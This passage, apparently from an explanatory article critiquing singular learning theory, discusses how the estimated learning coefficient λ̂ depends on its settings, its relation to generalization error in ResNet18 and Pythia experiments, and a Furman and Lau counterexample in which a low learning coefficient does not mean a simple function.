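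The formula therefore cannot explain the size of the effect. The fits also use the number of allowed values, but the theory predicts a linear relationship with its logarithm. A simpler explanation is that rounding and sampling both perturb the weights, so both show how sensitive the loss is to such changes. Both quantities also generally rise during training, so a strong correlation within a single run is weaker evidence than it looks.

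The settings also make λ̂ hard to interpret as an estimate of λ. The researchers chose nβ = 30 because the standard choice, β = 1/log n, did not give stable estimates. That standard choice would give nβ = 30 for a dataset of only about 150 observations. They set γ to 300, so for a quadratic loss a direction needs a curvature of 10 to add half its full contribution. Each chain ran for only 100 to 200 steps, and for the largest model one estimate still took about 3.5 hours on a single high-end graphics processor. The researchers acknowledge that λ̂ is sensitive to such choices and probably differs from the true coefficient. The results show that λ̂ contains useful information about these networks, but the experiments did not test whether it equals λ or λ(n).

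### Generalization

The generalization error of an exact posterior is about λ(n)/n, so a good estimate of λ(n) would predict it. In the million-parameter example with the truth drawn from the prior, the error at n = 10,000 is about 0.0078 nats. Replacing λ(n) with λ̂ at γ = 1 gives 0.0026 nats, a third of the correct value, while replacing it with λ gives 50 nats.

Gradient descent does not sample the posterior, so whether λ̂ is informative about the networks it trains is a separate question. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a convolutional network, on the CIFAR-10 images while varying one training setting at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each led to a lower λ̂ and higher test accuracy. Training loss reached zero in most of these runs, so it could not have distinguished them. These results are evidence that λ̂ can rank similar networks, but they come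 from one architecture and one dataset, and the training settings could affect λ̂ and accuracy through separate mechanisms.

In most of the Pythia models, however, λ̂ rises smoothly during training while the models get better at predicting text. This is consistent with the free energy formula, in which a large enough drop in loss can outweigh an increase in complexity. Comparing λ̂ alone is therefore informative only between networks that fit the data about equally well.

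A low λ does not guarantee a simple function either. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* gives the usual argument for a connection, which is that regions with a low learning coefficient have more volume, they dominate the posterior when there is enough data, and they may correspond to simple functions. Furman and Lau give a model in which the last step fails. Its output is w⁸f_1(x) + (1 − w⁸)f_2(x), where w is between 0 and 1, f_1 is the identity and f_2 is a random lookup table. If the truth is f_1, λ is 1/2, but if it is f_2, λ is only 1/16, because the loss near w = 0 is proportional to w¹⁶. The random table is therefore easier to represent in this model than the identity. Furman and Lau suspect that neural networks behave more sensibly, but say that nobody knows whether the connection between λ and generalization holds outside Bayesian learning.
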